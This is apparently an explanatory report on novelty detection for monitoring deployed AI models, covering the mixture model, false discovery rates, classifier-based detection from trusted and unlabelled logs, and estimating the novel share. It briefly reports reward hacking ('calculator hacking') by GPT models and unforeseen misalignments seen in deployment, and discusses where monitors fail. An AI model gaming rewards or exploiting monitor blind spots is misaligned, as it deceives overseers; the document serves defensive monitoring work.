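# Novelty detection with unlabelled data for monitoring deployed AI models

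## What a monitor has to decide, and the data it has

Novelty detection is the task of finding items in new data that differ in kind from anything in earlier data. Banks use it to detect fraud, manufacturers to notice failing machines, and health services to spot disease outbreaks. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) traces formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the nineteenth century. Novelty detection also applies to deployed AI models, because people send them requests that their developers never foresaw, and the models sometimes respond in ways that testing did not reveal.

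Watching for such cases is part of monitoring. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use the term for any measurement of a system after it is at least partly in operation. They argue that tests before release cannot replace monitoring, because developers mostly run those tests in controlled settings and a generative model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

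### Items, scores and alarms

A monitor for a deployed model, such as a chatbot that receives a million requests a day, works on items. An item may be a request, a reply, a whole conversation or, where the model acts as an agent, a log of its actions. A detector gives each item a score, which is meant to be higher the less the item resembles ordinary traffic. Any item that scores above a threshold raises an alarm, and either a person reviews it or software holds it back.

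An item is nominal if it is of the ordinary kind that the monitor should let pass, and novel if it is of a kind absent from the data that the operator trusts. A novel item can be harmless, as the first requests in a language missing from the trusted data probably are. A well-known type of fraud is harmful but not novel, and a filter built for it will handle it better than a novelty detector.

Finding a good score and finding a good threshold are separate problems. Most detectors only produce a score, which ranks items from most to least suspicious. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) complain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that in practice people then pick the threshold by intuition or by looking at a plot, and so cannot say how often it will flag ordinary items by mistake. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report had the same trouble with deployed AI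 systems. They wanted agreed baselines, and agreed deviations from them that would trigger a review.

### Why labelled novelties are missing

Developers cannot collect labelled examples of novel items in advance, because a kind of item stops being novel once they have gathered examples of it. They therefore lack the data to train an ordinary classifier and measure its errors. Labels are scarce even after novel items have appeared. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference labels among the main barriers to monitoring, since labels for live traffic are often late, expensive or never available.

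Developers have records of past failures, which are worth using because, according to Ruff and colleagues, known anomalies can improve a detector significantly. But these records cannot stand in for future failures. Anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, so anomalies do not form a single class that a handful of past cases could represent.

An experiment on images shows how little the wrong examples can help a detector. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, tested outlier exposure, a method that trains a detector on nominal images plus unrelated pictures that serve as known outliers. It made almost no errors when the nominal images were photographs of house numbers and the novel ones came from a very different collection. They then split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes,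 into five nominal classes and five novel ones. At the threshold that caught 95% of the novel images, the detector correctly passed only 41% of the nominal ones. This split is hard for any method, so the drop alone proves little, but a plain ensemble of networks that had seen no outliers passed 39%, so the outliers had added almost nothing.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning a high score in training by means the developers did not intend) that was new with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. The paper also tested how well prompts that had made earlier models misbehave predicted whether a given misbehaviour would become more or less common in the next release. Of 13 large changes, the old prompts predicted the direction of seven correctly, about as many as expected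 by chance. Fresh replies to a random sample of real conversations predicted 12 correctly. The numbers are small and concern the frequency of known misbehaviours, not the discovery of new ones, but they suggest that past failures are not representative of how a new model will misbehave.

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes "unknown unknowns" that come to light only under the full range of real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had not covered, and the company paused access. It then built tests from those failures, and these should help when the same failures recur.

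### Three data situations

What a detector can learn depends on which data the operator has.

A monitor has the least information when it has only a trusted sample. This is a set of items known or assumed to be nominal, for instance because an expert has checked them or because they come from a controlled trial. The usual approach, one-class detection, estimates the probability density p(x) of nominal data and flags every point x where p(x) is below some cutoff.

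A detector that treats sparse regions as novel can err in two ways, which Ruff and colleagues illustrate with pictures of cats as the nominal data. The LaPerm is a rare breed, so its pictures lie in a sparse region and a one-class detector may well flag them, although a LaPerm is a cat. A dog whose fur resembles that of a common cat may lie in a dense region when images are compared by their pixels, and so go unflagged. A better representation of the images helps with the dog, but the cutoff on density still rests on a guess about where novelties fall. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) makes that guess explicit by stating that the cutoff is the best possible rule if novelties are spread evenly over the region that nominal data occupy. New kinds of request to a chatbot need not be spread that way.

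An operator with a running system usually also has its logs, which are an unlabelled mixture of nominal and novel items. Blanchard and colleagues study this combination of trusted and unlabelled data. The novelties in the logs shift the unlabelled sample away from the trusted one, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that a detector can exploit this shift without any assumption about what the novelties look like. In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) start from the same two kinds of sample, which they call "clean" and "contaminated". The approach needs some novelties to be in the logs, and Țifrea and colleagues warn that their own method does not suit problems where outliers are extremely rare.

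In the case with the most data, the operator also has labelled novelties. If these represent future novelties, the task is ordinary two-class classification, but past failures do not represent future ones.

Researchers name these situations inconsistently, so a newcomer can easily misread a paper. Blanchard and colleagues call trusted plus unlabelled data "semi-supervised". Others use the word for trusted data alone, which Ruff and colleagues call "confusing terminology"; they reserve it for unlabelled data with a few labelled items, both normal and anomalous. *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data* (2024) uses it for methods that add labelled anomalies to unlabelled data. It is safer to check what data a method was trained on than to rely on the term.

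The word "positive" can also be confusing, because it has two opposite meanings here. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier from unlabelled data plus labelled examples of one class, which is called the positive class. When PU methods are used for novelty detection from trusted data, the positive class is the nominal one. For alarms, "positive" means flagged as novel, so a "false positive" is a nominal item that the monitor has flagged. The symbol α also varies in meaning. Liu and colleagues use it for the share of novel items, while Blanchard and colleagues use it for the highest false positive rate that the operator will accept.

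### The mixture model

One equation describes the two samples. Let P0 be the probability distribution of nominal items, P1 that of novel items, and π the novel share, meaning the fraction of deployment traffic that is novel. An unlabelled item then has the distribution

P_X = (1 − π)P0 + πP1.

The trusted sample is drawn from P0 and the unlabelled sample from P_X. Each unlabelled item comes from P1 with probability π and from P0 otherwise, with no record of which. There is no separate sample from P1. Blanchard and colleagues assume no knowledge of P0, P1, P_X or π beyond what the two samples contain. P0 and P1 may overlap, so the same request could have come from either, and P1 may include several unrelated kinds of novelty.

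The mixture model also assumes that the nominal part of live traffic has the same distribution, P0, as the trusted sample. If the trusted sample dates from the spring and students return with homework in the autumn, the model can only treat the homework as part of P1. A detector trained on the two samples can't tell innocent differences between them from worrying ones, so the operator has to prevent the innocent ones through the choice of trusted data or sort them out when the alarms arrive.

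### Three error rates, and why they differ

The false positive rate is the fraction of nominal items that the monitor flags. The missed-novelty rate is the fraction of novel items that it fails to flag, and recall is one minus this rate. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected fraction of flagged items that are nominal, where the fraction is set to zero if the monitor flags nothing.

A detector can have a low false positive rate but a high FDR. Suppose 100 of the chatbot's 1,000,000 daily requests are novel, so π is 0.0001, and the detector has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 80%. The results for one day would be as follows.

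| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal requests | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Novel requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All requests | about 1,080 | about 998,920 | 1,000,000 |

Of about 1,080 alarms, 80 are right, which is 7.4%. The other 92.6% are false discoveries, even though the detector errs on only one nominal request in a thousand. There are simply ten thousand times as many nominal requests as novel ones. In general, with false positive rate f and recall r, the share of alarms that are right is about

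πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

By the same formula, reducing false positives helps much more than improving recall. Raising recall from 80% to 100% increases the share of correct alarms only to about 9%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, increases it to 44%. For half the alarms to be correct at 80% recall, the detector can flag at most about one nominal request in 12,500.

The argument comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies it to a small network that produces a million audit records a day, about 20 of them traces of an attack. If a detector caught every attack and had a false positive rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be right. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be right. Axelsson expected that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms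 would soon learn to ignore them all, but he did not test this.

A share of one in 10,000 is realistic for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Williams and colleagues found rates on the order of 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns for many misbehaviours of the model itself. OpenAI had already defined these kinds, so the figures don't directly measure how common novel kinds are. A new kind may be rarer still, or may spread quickly. Rates can be hard to forecast even for known kinds. For GPT-5.4, the researchers' method forecast calculator hacking at 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 35.2.

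The error rates also differ in how hard they are to measure. An operator can estimate the false positive rate by running the detector on trusted items held out of training and counting the alarms. Reviewers can estimate the FDR by reading a sample of alarms from deployment, but predicting it beforehand requires π and the recall, and the operator knows neither. Missed novelties are the hardest to count. In the example, there are 20 among almost a million requests that raised no alarm, so a reviewer reading those requests at random would have to read about 50,000 on average to find one.

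### Batches, future items and streams

Error rates refer to some set of items, and three different sets occur in practice.

An operator may want to label the items in a fixed batch, such as last week's logs. The detector is then trained on the same unlabelled items it has to sort, which statisticians call the transductive setting. The operator has all the items before making any decision, so the threshold can depend on the whole batch, and a method that keeps the FDR low can be applied to a definite list of alarms.

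The operator may instead want a detector for future items from the same source. Blanchard and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both address this task. The operator trains the detector on one unlabelled sample and applies it to later items, assuming that these follow the same P_X, with the same kinds of novelty in the same proportion. Such a detector can also label the old batch, but labels for the old batch do not by themselves provide a rule for new items.

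Repeating the exercise at intervals is a compromise between the two. Țifrea and colleagues describe a hospital that retrains its detector every weekend on that week's unlabelled X-rays, sends the suspicious ones to specialists, and adds the specialists' labels to the training data. A delay of a few days may be tolerable when the aim is to notice a new variant of a disease. An operator who wants to stop a chatbot's reply before the user reads it can't wait that long, and Țifrea and colleagues say that this family of methods is a poor fit for real-time detection.

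A deployed model produces an endless stream of items, and the monitor must decide about each one before the later ones arrive. Because the stream never ends, even a small fixed false positive rate lets false alarms accumulate without limit. The stream's distribution, including its nominal part, also drifts over time, so a threshold that was right at launch can become wrong even if the detector hasn't changed.

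## Detecting novelty by comparing trusted data with unlabelled data

If an operator knew the distributions P0 of nominal items and P1 of novel items, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would give the best detector. Let h0(x) and h1(x) be the probability densities of P0 and P1 at x. The likelihood ratio h1(x)/h0(x) is how many times more likely x is under P1 than under P0. The best detector flags items whose ratio exceeds a cutoff. It misses the fewest novelties of any detector with the same false positive rate.

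The operator cannot estimate this ratio directly because they have no sample from P1. Scott and Blanchard (2009) showed in *Novelty detection* that another ratio, which the operator can estimate, leads to the same detector. Blanchard and colleagues then worked out the theory and tested it.

### From two samples to a classifier

Write h_X for the density of unlabelled items. The mixture model gives h_X = (1 − π)h0 + πh1, and dividing both sides by h0 gives

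h_X(x)/h0(x) = (1 − π) + π · h1(x)/h0(x).

The right-hand side is the likelihood ratio h1/h0 multiplied by π, plus a constant. As long as π is above 0, h_X/h0 ranks items in the same order as h1/h0, so a cutoff on h_X/h0 picks out the same items as some cutoff on h1/h0. The operator has samples from both h_X and h0.

The operator can use any ordinary two-class classifier to score novelty. They label every trusted item 0 and every unlabelled item 1, although most of the unlabelled items may be nominal, and train the classifier to tell the two samples apart. If the samples are equally large, an ideal classifier gives each item a probability r/(1 + r) of having come from the unlabelled sample, where r is h_X/h0. This probability rises with r, so it can serve as the novelty score.

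Suppose π is 0.01. An item 50 times likelier under P1 than under P0 gets the ratio 0.99 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49, while an item that is impossible under P1 gets 0.99. As classifier outputs, these are 59.8% and 49.7%. The two items are still ranked in the same order as they would be by P1/P0, but their scores are much closer together. A classifier can rank items as well as possible and still score poorly on accuracy, the usual measure. At this π, no classifier can assign more than 50.5% of items to the right sample, because 99% of the unlabelled items come from the same distribution as the trusted ones.

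The operator sets the threshold by scoring trusted items held out of training and choosing a value that a fraction α of them exceed, because the classifier's usual 50% cutoff has no special meaning here. With 10,000 held-out items and α = 0.1%, the threshold goes between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores. The false positive rate depends only on P0, so the operator does not need to know π. Some earlier methods for the same kind of data, based on logistic regression, assumed that π was known.

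This calibration can fail if the detector scores the same unlabelled items it was trained on. A flexible classifier can memorise that a particular item was labelled 1 and give it a high score for that reason alone, while held-out trusted items get no such boost. Particle physicists have met this problem because they use the same reduction to search for unknown particles, with known kinds of collisions as the nominal data. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) warns against applying the classifier to the events used in training. *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025) searched data from the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider, training on one part of the data and evaluating on the rest. An operator with a fixed batch of logs can split it in half, train a detector on each half, and use each detector to score the other half.

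### The regret bound and the cost of rarity

The argument also works without densities. Let R0 be the false positive rate, R1 the missed-novelty rate, and R_X the fraction of unlabelled items that the detector does not flag. Then

R_X = πR1 + (1 − π)(1 − R0).

With R0 fixed at α, the second term is constant, so the detector with the smallest R_X also has the smallest R1. The operator therefore needs to find the detector that flags the most unlabelled data among those that flag a fraction α of trusted data. Any alarms beyond those expected from nominal items must come from novelties.

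A real classifier only approximates this optimum, and Theorem 1 of Blanchard and colleagues bounds the damage. Let L_X be the amount by which R_X exceeds its minimum, let L1 be the same for R1, and suppose the false positive rate exceeds α by at most ε. Then

L1 ≤ (LX + (1 − π)ε) / π, where LX stands for L_X.

The factor 1/π arises because novelties make up only a share π of the unlabelled data. When π is 0.01, missing an extra tenth of the novelties lowers the fraction of unlabelled items flagged by only 0.1 percentage points, so an error of that size in the fraction can hide those misses. At π = 0.0001, the share in the chatbot example, an error of 0.01 percentage points is enough to make the bound uninformative.

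Rarer novelties therefore take more data to detect. Blanchard and colleagues apply the theorem to families of classifiers with limited flexibility, measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. The excess missed-novelty rate is then at most a constant times an error term divided by π, where the error term shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample sizes. If π falls tenfold, both samples must be about a hundred times as large to keep the bound the same.

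Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, proved that no method can improve on the square root by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case, for any family with a VC dimension of three or more. Their worst case covers all pairs of distributions, but here one distribution is mostly a copy of the other, so the hundredfold figure is not a proven minimum.

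The chatbot example shows why so much data is necessary. The detector flagged about 1,000 nominal and 80 novel requests out of a million in a day. Even if the operator knew P0 exactly, the number of nominal requests in a region of that size would vary by about 32 from day to day by chance. An excess of 80 is 2.5 times that, which would be noticeable in a region chosen beforehand. But a classifier searches a vast number of possible regions, and some of them will show an equally large excess by chance. In a hundred days of logs, the excess would be 8,000, about 25 times the chance variation of 320, and chance would produce an excess that large in few regions.

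### Where one-class detection goes wrong

The likelihood ratio also shows why one-class detection relies on novelties being spread evenly over the nominal region. A cutoff on the density h0 is equivalent to a cutoff on 1/h0, which ranks items in the same order as h1/h0 if h1 is constant there. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) notes that researchers often make this assumption by approximating the distribution of anomalies as uniform.

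Whether novelties are spread evenly also depends on how the operator represents the items. Novelties spread evenly over a range of message lengths are not spread evenly over the logarithm of length, so switching to the logarithm can change the one-class ranking. The likelihood ratio stays the same, because a re-encoding that loses no information rescales h0 and h1 by the same factor at each point.

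The difference matters most when novelties lie among the most ordinary items. Suppose requests for help with short Python scripts make up 5% of the chatbot's nominal traffic, and a new kind of abuse takes the same form and accounts for half of all novel items. Let π be 2%. A one-class detector would flag this dense region last. But the region's share of the unlabelled sample is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 50% = 5.9%. Among 100,000 requests, that is 5,900, compared with the 5,000 expected from the trusted data and a chance variation of only about 70. Scott and Blanchard make the general point that a single novelty in a dense region looks nominal, but many novelties there make the data more concentrated than nominal items alone would.

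Knowing that a region contains more requests than expected does not tell the operator which ones are novel. About 1,000 of the 5,900 requests in this region are novel, so if the classifier cannot separate them any further, 83% of the alarms from the region will be false. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier could flag only 2% of the region. It would do better with a representation in which the abusive scripts looked different from the innocent ones.

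### When the logs contain no novelties

If π is 0, both samples come from P0 and the ideal ratio is 1 everywhere. A classifier trained on finite samples then ranks items by accidents of sampling. The threshold gives no warning of this, because the detector goes on flagging a fraction α of nominal items as designed. (The same paper derives a lower bound on π, which can show that novelties are present.)

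Blanchard and colleagues propose a hybrid method to guard against the possibility that the unlabelled sample contains no real novelties. The operator mixes a small proportion p of artificial points into the unlabelled sample, spread uniformly over the region that contains the nominal data. If there are no real novelties, the classifier learns to separate trusted data from uniform data, which amounts to one-class detection. When there are enough real novelties to outweigh the artificial points, the classifier learns to find them.

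The proportion p is awkward to choose. When π is 0, p takes over the role of π in the regret bound, so a very small p makes learning hard. When π is above 0, the bound becomes

L1 ≤ (LX + (1 − π)(1 − p)ε + p) / (π(1 − p)).

This protection loosens the bound by adding p to the numerator. If p and π are both 0.01, that term alone contributes slightly more than 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only if p is much smaller than π, and the operator does not know π. The uniform distribution is only a default, and the operator can draw the artificial points from any other guess about novelties. Some other guess seems unavoidable for text, because it is unclear what "uniform" would mean there.

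### What the 2010 experiments found

Blanchard and colleagues tested the reduction on 18 standard two-class data sets with between 2 and 300 features. They treated one class as nominal and the other as novel, and used only the nominal training examples, which formed the trusted sample. They discarded test items to set π at 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 or 0, then used one half of the test data as the unlabelled sample and the other half for evaluation. They repeated this over 100 random splits for most data sets and 20 for the other two.

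The one-class detector was a kernel density estimate, which sums smooth bumps centred on each of the trusted items. The detector built on the reduction divided a kernel density estimate from the unlabelled sample by one from the trusted sample. Three hybrids added points drawn uniformly at random, equal in number to 10%, 50% or 100% of the unlabelled sample. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random novel item scores higher than a random nominal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

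Four of the data sets show the range of outcomes. The one-class detector does not use the unlabelled sample, so its AUC is the same at every π.

| Data set (features) | One-class | Reduction, π = 0.5 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.1 | π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana (2) | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.540 |
| heart (13) | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| waveform (21) | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
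| splice (60) | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |

On the splice data, the one-class detector did worse than guessing, which means novel items tended to lie in denser nominal regions than nominal items did. On the two-dimensional banana data, the classes are well separated, and unlabelled data helped little. At π = 0, the reduction was close to guessing on nearly all the data sets, as the theory predicts.

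The researchers also ranked the five methods on each data set, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and averaged each method's ranks.

| π | One-class | Reduction | Hybrid, 10% | Hybrid, 50% | Hybrid, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.28 | 1.94 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.44 |
| 0.2 | 3.28 | 3.83 | 2.72 | 2.56 | 2.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 3.06 | 2.28 | 2.83 |
| 0 | 1.89 | 4.39 | 3.11 | 2.89 | 2.72 |

Two methods differed significantly if their average ranks were more than 1.30 apart. The reduction clearly beat one-class detection at π = 0.5 and clearly lost to it at π = 0. At π = 0.1 and π = 0.2, the hybrid with 50% uniform points ranked best, but its lead over one-class detection was not significant. The plain reduction ranked last at both values. In practice, the hybrids still worked when they had far more artificial points than the bound would justify.

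These results are less discouraging for rare novelties than they look, because the samples were tiny. The unlabelled sample for the heart data had at most 50 items, so it had at most five novelties at π = 0.1. A chatbot's logs are far larger. But no experiment tested a π between 0 and 0.1, and the AUC averages over all false positive rates, while a monitor has to operate at very low ones.

The reduction's advantage over one-class detection tended to be largest on data sets with at least 18 features. Cheng, Singh and Nachman (2024), in *Incorporating Physical Priors into Weakly-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, report that classifiers trained to distinguish collider data from a reference lose much of their sensitivity when the signal is too rare or many features are unhelpful. This is compatible with the first finding, because many features can harm one-class detection even more. Cheng and colleagues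 built in knowledge of a class of possible signals, which let them find signals about ten times rarer than earlier methods could. The gain depends on the true signal belonging to that class, and an operator looking for unknown kinds of request has no comparable theory to draw on.

### A trusted sample that contains novelties

Trusted data are rarely perfectly clean. Patra and Ben Taieb give the example of maintenance records that already include unnoticed defects. Suppose a fraction ρ of the trusted sample is novel, and write L for the likelihood ratio h1/h0. The classifier then estimates

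((1 − π) + πL) / ((1 − ρ) + ρL).

The derivative of this expression with respect to L is (π − ρ)/((1 − ρ) + ρL)², which is positive whenever ρ is below π. The ranking is therefore preserved as long as the trusted sample has a smaller proportion of novel items than the unlabelled one. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017) give this proof for particle physics in *Classification without labels*, and Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) derive an equivalent condition for training data with wrong labels in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*. If ρ equals π, the two samples are indistinguishable, and if ρ is larger, the order reverses and the most novel items get the lowest scores.

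Contamination weakens the contrast. With π = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005, the item that is 50 times likelier under P1 gets a ratio of about 1.20 instead of 1.49, and no item, however novel, can score above π/ρ = 2. Metodiev and colleagues saw performance decline as the two fractions approached each other. Their simulated task was to tell apart the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce. A network trained on mixtures of 80% and 20% quarks did about as well as one trained on true labels, but a monitor can expect a far smaller gap between the fractions.

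The proof also assumes that the novelties in both samples follow the same P1. If there are several kinds of novelty, each in its own region, a kind's rank depends on how its share has changed. A kind that rises from 0.1% of the trusted sample to 0.5% of the logs gets a ratio of 5, while one that falls from 0.5% to 0.1% gets 0.2 and ranks below nearly everything nominal. So an operator who uses last month's logs as the trusted sample will find kinds that have become more common since then, but will overlook an abuse that was already established.

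The threshold is more sensitive than the ranking. If the operator sets it so that a fraction α of the contaminated trusted sample lies above it, and the detector has recall r, then

α = (1 − ρ)R0 + ρr.

Since a useful detector flags novel items more often than nominal ones, the true false positive rate R0 is below α, and the detector misses more novel items. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for nominal items and mean 2 for novel ones, and 15% of the trusted sample is novel. A target of 5% puts the threshold at 2.52, where the true false positive rate is only about 0.6% and recall is 30%. With clean data, the threshold would be 1.64 and recall would be 64%.

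The equation also implies that recall cannot exceed α/ρ. A detector calibrated for a 0.1% false positive rate on a trusted sample with 0.5% novelties can catch at most a fifth of them, however good its ranking. If fewer than one in 10,000 examples in the trusted sample are novelties, the effect at this α is small.

Experiments on images show that outliers in the reference data cause a detector to miss more outliers, and that an attempt to fix this can easily backfire. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) reports tests on six sets of images with a target false positive rate of 1%. When 1%, 3% and 5% of the reference data were outliers, the actual false positive rates averaged 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4%. At 5% contamination, the detector would have caught nearly twice as many outliers with a clean reference set.

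Deleting the highest-scoring reference items, in the proportion thought to be outliers, overcorrected. It also removed nominal items and raised the false positive rate to 3.6%. Having someone label the 50 highest-scoring items, and deleting only the confirmed outliers, kept the rate at or below 1% and recovered most of the lost detections. A formula can also make the correction, but Yao and colleagues found that it needs a deliberate underestimate of the contamination, because an unbiased estimate did not reliably keep the false positive rate under its limit.

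### When the nominal parts differ

The reduction depends most heavily on the mixture model's assumption that nominal traffic still follows P0. If it follows a different density h0′, the classifier estimates

(1 − π)h0′/h0 + πh1/h0,

and when π is small the first term dominates. Take π = 0.01 again, and suppose that requests for recipes grow from 2% to 3% of nominal traffic before a holiday. Their ratio becomes about 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.49, the same as for an item 50 times likelier under P1. At π = 0.0001, growth of only half a percent in the recipes' share would be enough to match such an item. The false positive rate in deployment also departs from the one measured on trusted data, since the detector now prefers to flag the very items that have become more common.

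More data does not help, because the classifier only gets better at detecting a difference that is real but harmless. The difference may even be trivial. For example, if a tool stripped line breaks from the trusted requests but not from the logs, line breaks become the classifier's best sign of novelty.

Physicists regard this as the main practical difficulty. The ATLAS search in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* assumes that the two samples differ only in their proportions of signal and background. An earlier ATLAS search compared events in the mass range of interest with events from neighbouring ranges, whereas the newer one constructs a reference for the same range. *Domain Adaptation against Background Sculpting in Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2026) also identifies constructing a suitable reference as the main challenge. It tests methods against an idealised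 reference containing only background events from the right range, which is possible only in simulation.

For the operator of a chatbot, the closest equivalent is to draw the trusted sample from recent traffic, process it exactly as the logs are processed, and have reviewers remove the novelties they recognise. They will miss some, but this doesn't change the ranking as long as ρ stays below π, whereas a mismatch in the nominal part can distort it. A slightly contaminated recent sample may therefore work better than an older one that experts have vetted thoroughly. The recent sample takes a lot of work, because detecting rare novelties requires a large sample, and it has to be replaced as the traffic changes.

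## Estimating how much of the unlabelled data is novel

A classifier trained to separate trusted from unlabelled data can rank items well even if the novel share π is unknown. Estimating π is still useful because many methods for training neural networks on such data use it to correct the loss function, and a threshold that limits missed novelties depends on it. Testing a detector also requires π. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that error curves measured on labelled versus unlabelled data are biased, and that knowing the class proportions is enough to correct them.

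Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of held-out trusted items and 1.5% of unlabelled ones. In the notation used above, R0 is 0.5% and R_X, the fraction of unlabelled items not flagged, is 98.5%. The share of alarms that are false is then about

(1 − π)R0 / (1 − R_X).

When novelties are rare, 1 − π is close to 1 and the operator hardly needs π. About a third of the alarms are false (0.5/1.5), and putting π at 0 can only overstate that share. Recall is different, because it equals

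((1 − R_X) − (1 − π)R0) / π.

If π, the fraction of the unlabelled data that is novel, is 1.1%, the detector catches 91% of novelties. If π is 2%, it catches 51%, and if π is 5%, it catches 21%. All three cases produce the same alarm rates, so an operator who wants to know how many novelties the detector misses has to estimate π some other way.

### Why the data do not determine π

Unlimited data would not settle the matter. Suppose an operator knows P0 and P_X exactly and finds that P_X = 0.99P0 + 0.01P1. Now let P1′ be an equal mixture of P1 and P0. Then P_X = 0.98P0 + 0.02P1′ as well. In the chatbot example, the first equation could describe a new group of fraudsters who send 1% of requests, all of them unusual. The second could describe a group that sends 2% and behaves like everyone else half the time. In general, for any γ between 0 and 1 − π,

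P_X = (1 − π − γ)P0 + (π + γ)P1′, where P1′ = (πP1 + γP0) / (π + γ).

At the extreme, all the traffic is novel and P1 is simply P_X.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore estimate π*, the smallest novel share consistent with the data. This is the smallest a for which P_X = (1 − a)P0 + aQ for some probability distribution Q. They prove that π* is unique, and that it equals the true share if P1 is a "proper novelty distribution", meaning that P1 is not a mixture of P0 and another distribution. Later papers call this condition irreducibility.

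The density ratio h_X/h0 gives a more concrete picture. It equals (1 − π) + πL, where L is the likelihood ratio h1/h0, so its lowest value is 1 − π* and

π* = π(1 − L_min).

The two shares agree if L gets arbitrarily close to 0 somewhere, which means that some kind of nominal item almost never occurs among the novel ones. For example, if recipe requests are such a kind and make up 2% of the trusted sample, a π of 1% dilutes them to about 1.98% of the logs, and π can be estimated from this drop. But if every kind of ordinary request is at least 0.3 times as common among novel requests as among nominal ones, the data can reveal a share of at most 0.7%, even though π is still 1%.

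Estimates of π are therefore very sensitive to changes in nominal traffic. If recipes fall from 2% to 1.9% of requests, the ratio drops to 0.95 and π* becomes at least 5%, even with no novelties. Novelties in the trusted sample lower the estimate. If they make up a share ρ of it, the lowest ratio is (1 − π)/(1 − ρ), and the estimate tends to (π − ρ)/(1 − ρ). With π at 1% and ρ at 0.5%, the estimate tends to about 0.5%.

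### A lower bound from any detector

Any detector, good or bad, yields a lower bound on π. The flagged part of the unlabelled data consists of false alarms, (1 − π)R0, and detected novelties, which cannot exceed π. So

1 − R_X ≤ (1 − π)R0 + π,

and solving for π gives

π ≥ 1 − R_X / (1 − R0).

For the detector that flags 0.5% of trusted and 1.5% of unlabelled data, the bound is 1 − 0.985/0.995, or about 1.0%.

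With R1 as the missed-novelty rate, the bound equals π(1 − R1/(1 − R0)), so it falls short of π roughly in proportion to the novelties missed. The chatbot's detector, with 80% recall and π at 0.01%, would give a bound of 0.008%. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best bound over all possible classifiers is exactly π*. To reach it, a detector may have to flag nearly everything except a small region that contains no novelties, such as the recipes, which would make it useless for raising alarms.

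With finite samples, the operator has to allow for chance. Blanchard and colleagues show that, with m trusted and n unlabelled items,

π ≥ 1 − (R̂_X + ε_n) / (1 − R̂0 − ε_m)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The hats mark measured rates, and each ε is a margin of error that fails with probability at most δ. If the operator searches a whole family of classifiers for the best bound, the margins have to hold for all of them at once and grow with the family's VC dimension. It is cheaper to fix one detector and its threshold on part of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

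The choice of margin matters even for a single detector. A general-purpose margin, from Hoeffding's inequality, is √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 100,000 items in each sample and δ at 2.5%, this margin is 0.43 percentage points, and applying it to both samples reduces the bound from 1.0% to 0.14%. With 10,000 items, the bound falls to zero. But estimates of rates close to zero vary much less than this inequality allows. If 50 of 10,000 trusted items and 150 of 10,000 unlabelled ones raise alarms, exact binomial limits put the first rate below about 0.66% and the second above about 1.27%. The operator can then say with 95% confidence that π is at least 0.6%.

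A lower bound above zero also suggests that the logs contain novelties, although an operator who runs this test every day will need to correct for repeated testing. Strictly, the result shows only that P_X differs from P0, which could be due to novelties or a change in nominal traffic.

### Why there is no matching upper bound

An upper bound would be more reassuring, since it could show that novelties are rare. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful one exists without assumptions about the distributions. They consider rules that take the two samples and return a number that is at least π with probability 1 − δ, whatever P0, π and the proper novelty distribution P1 are. A rule that always returns 1 meets this requirement, and they prove that no rule can do meaningfully better if P0 includes events of arbitrarily small probability, as every distribution with a continuous part does.

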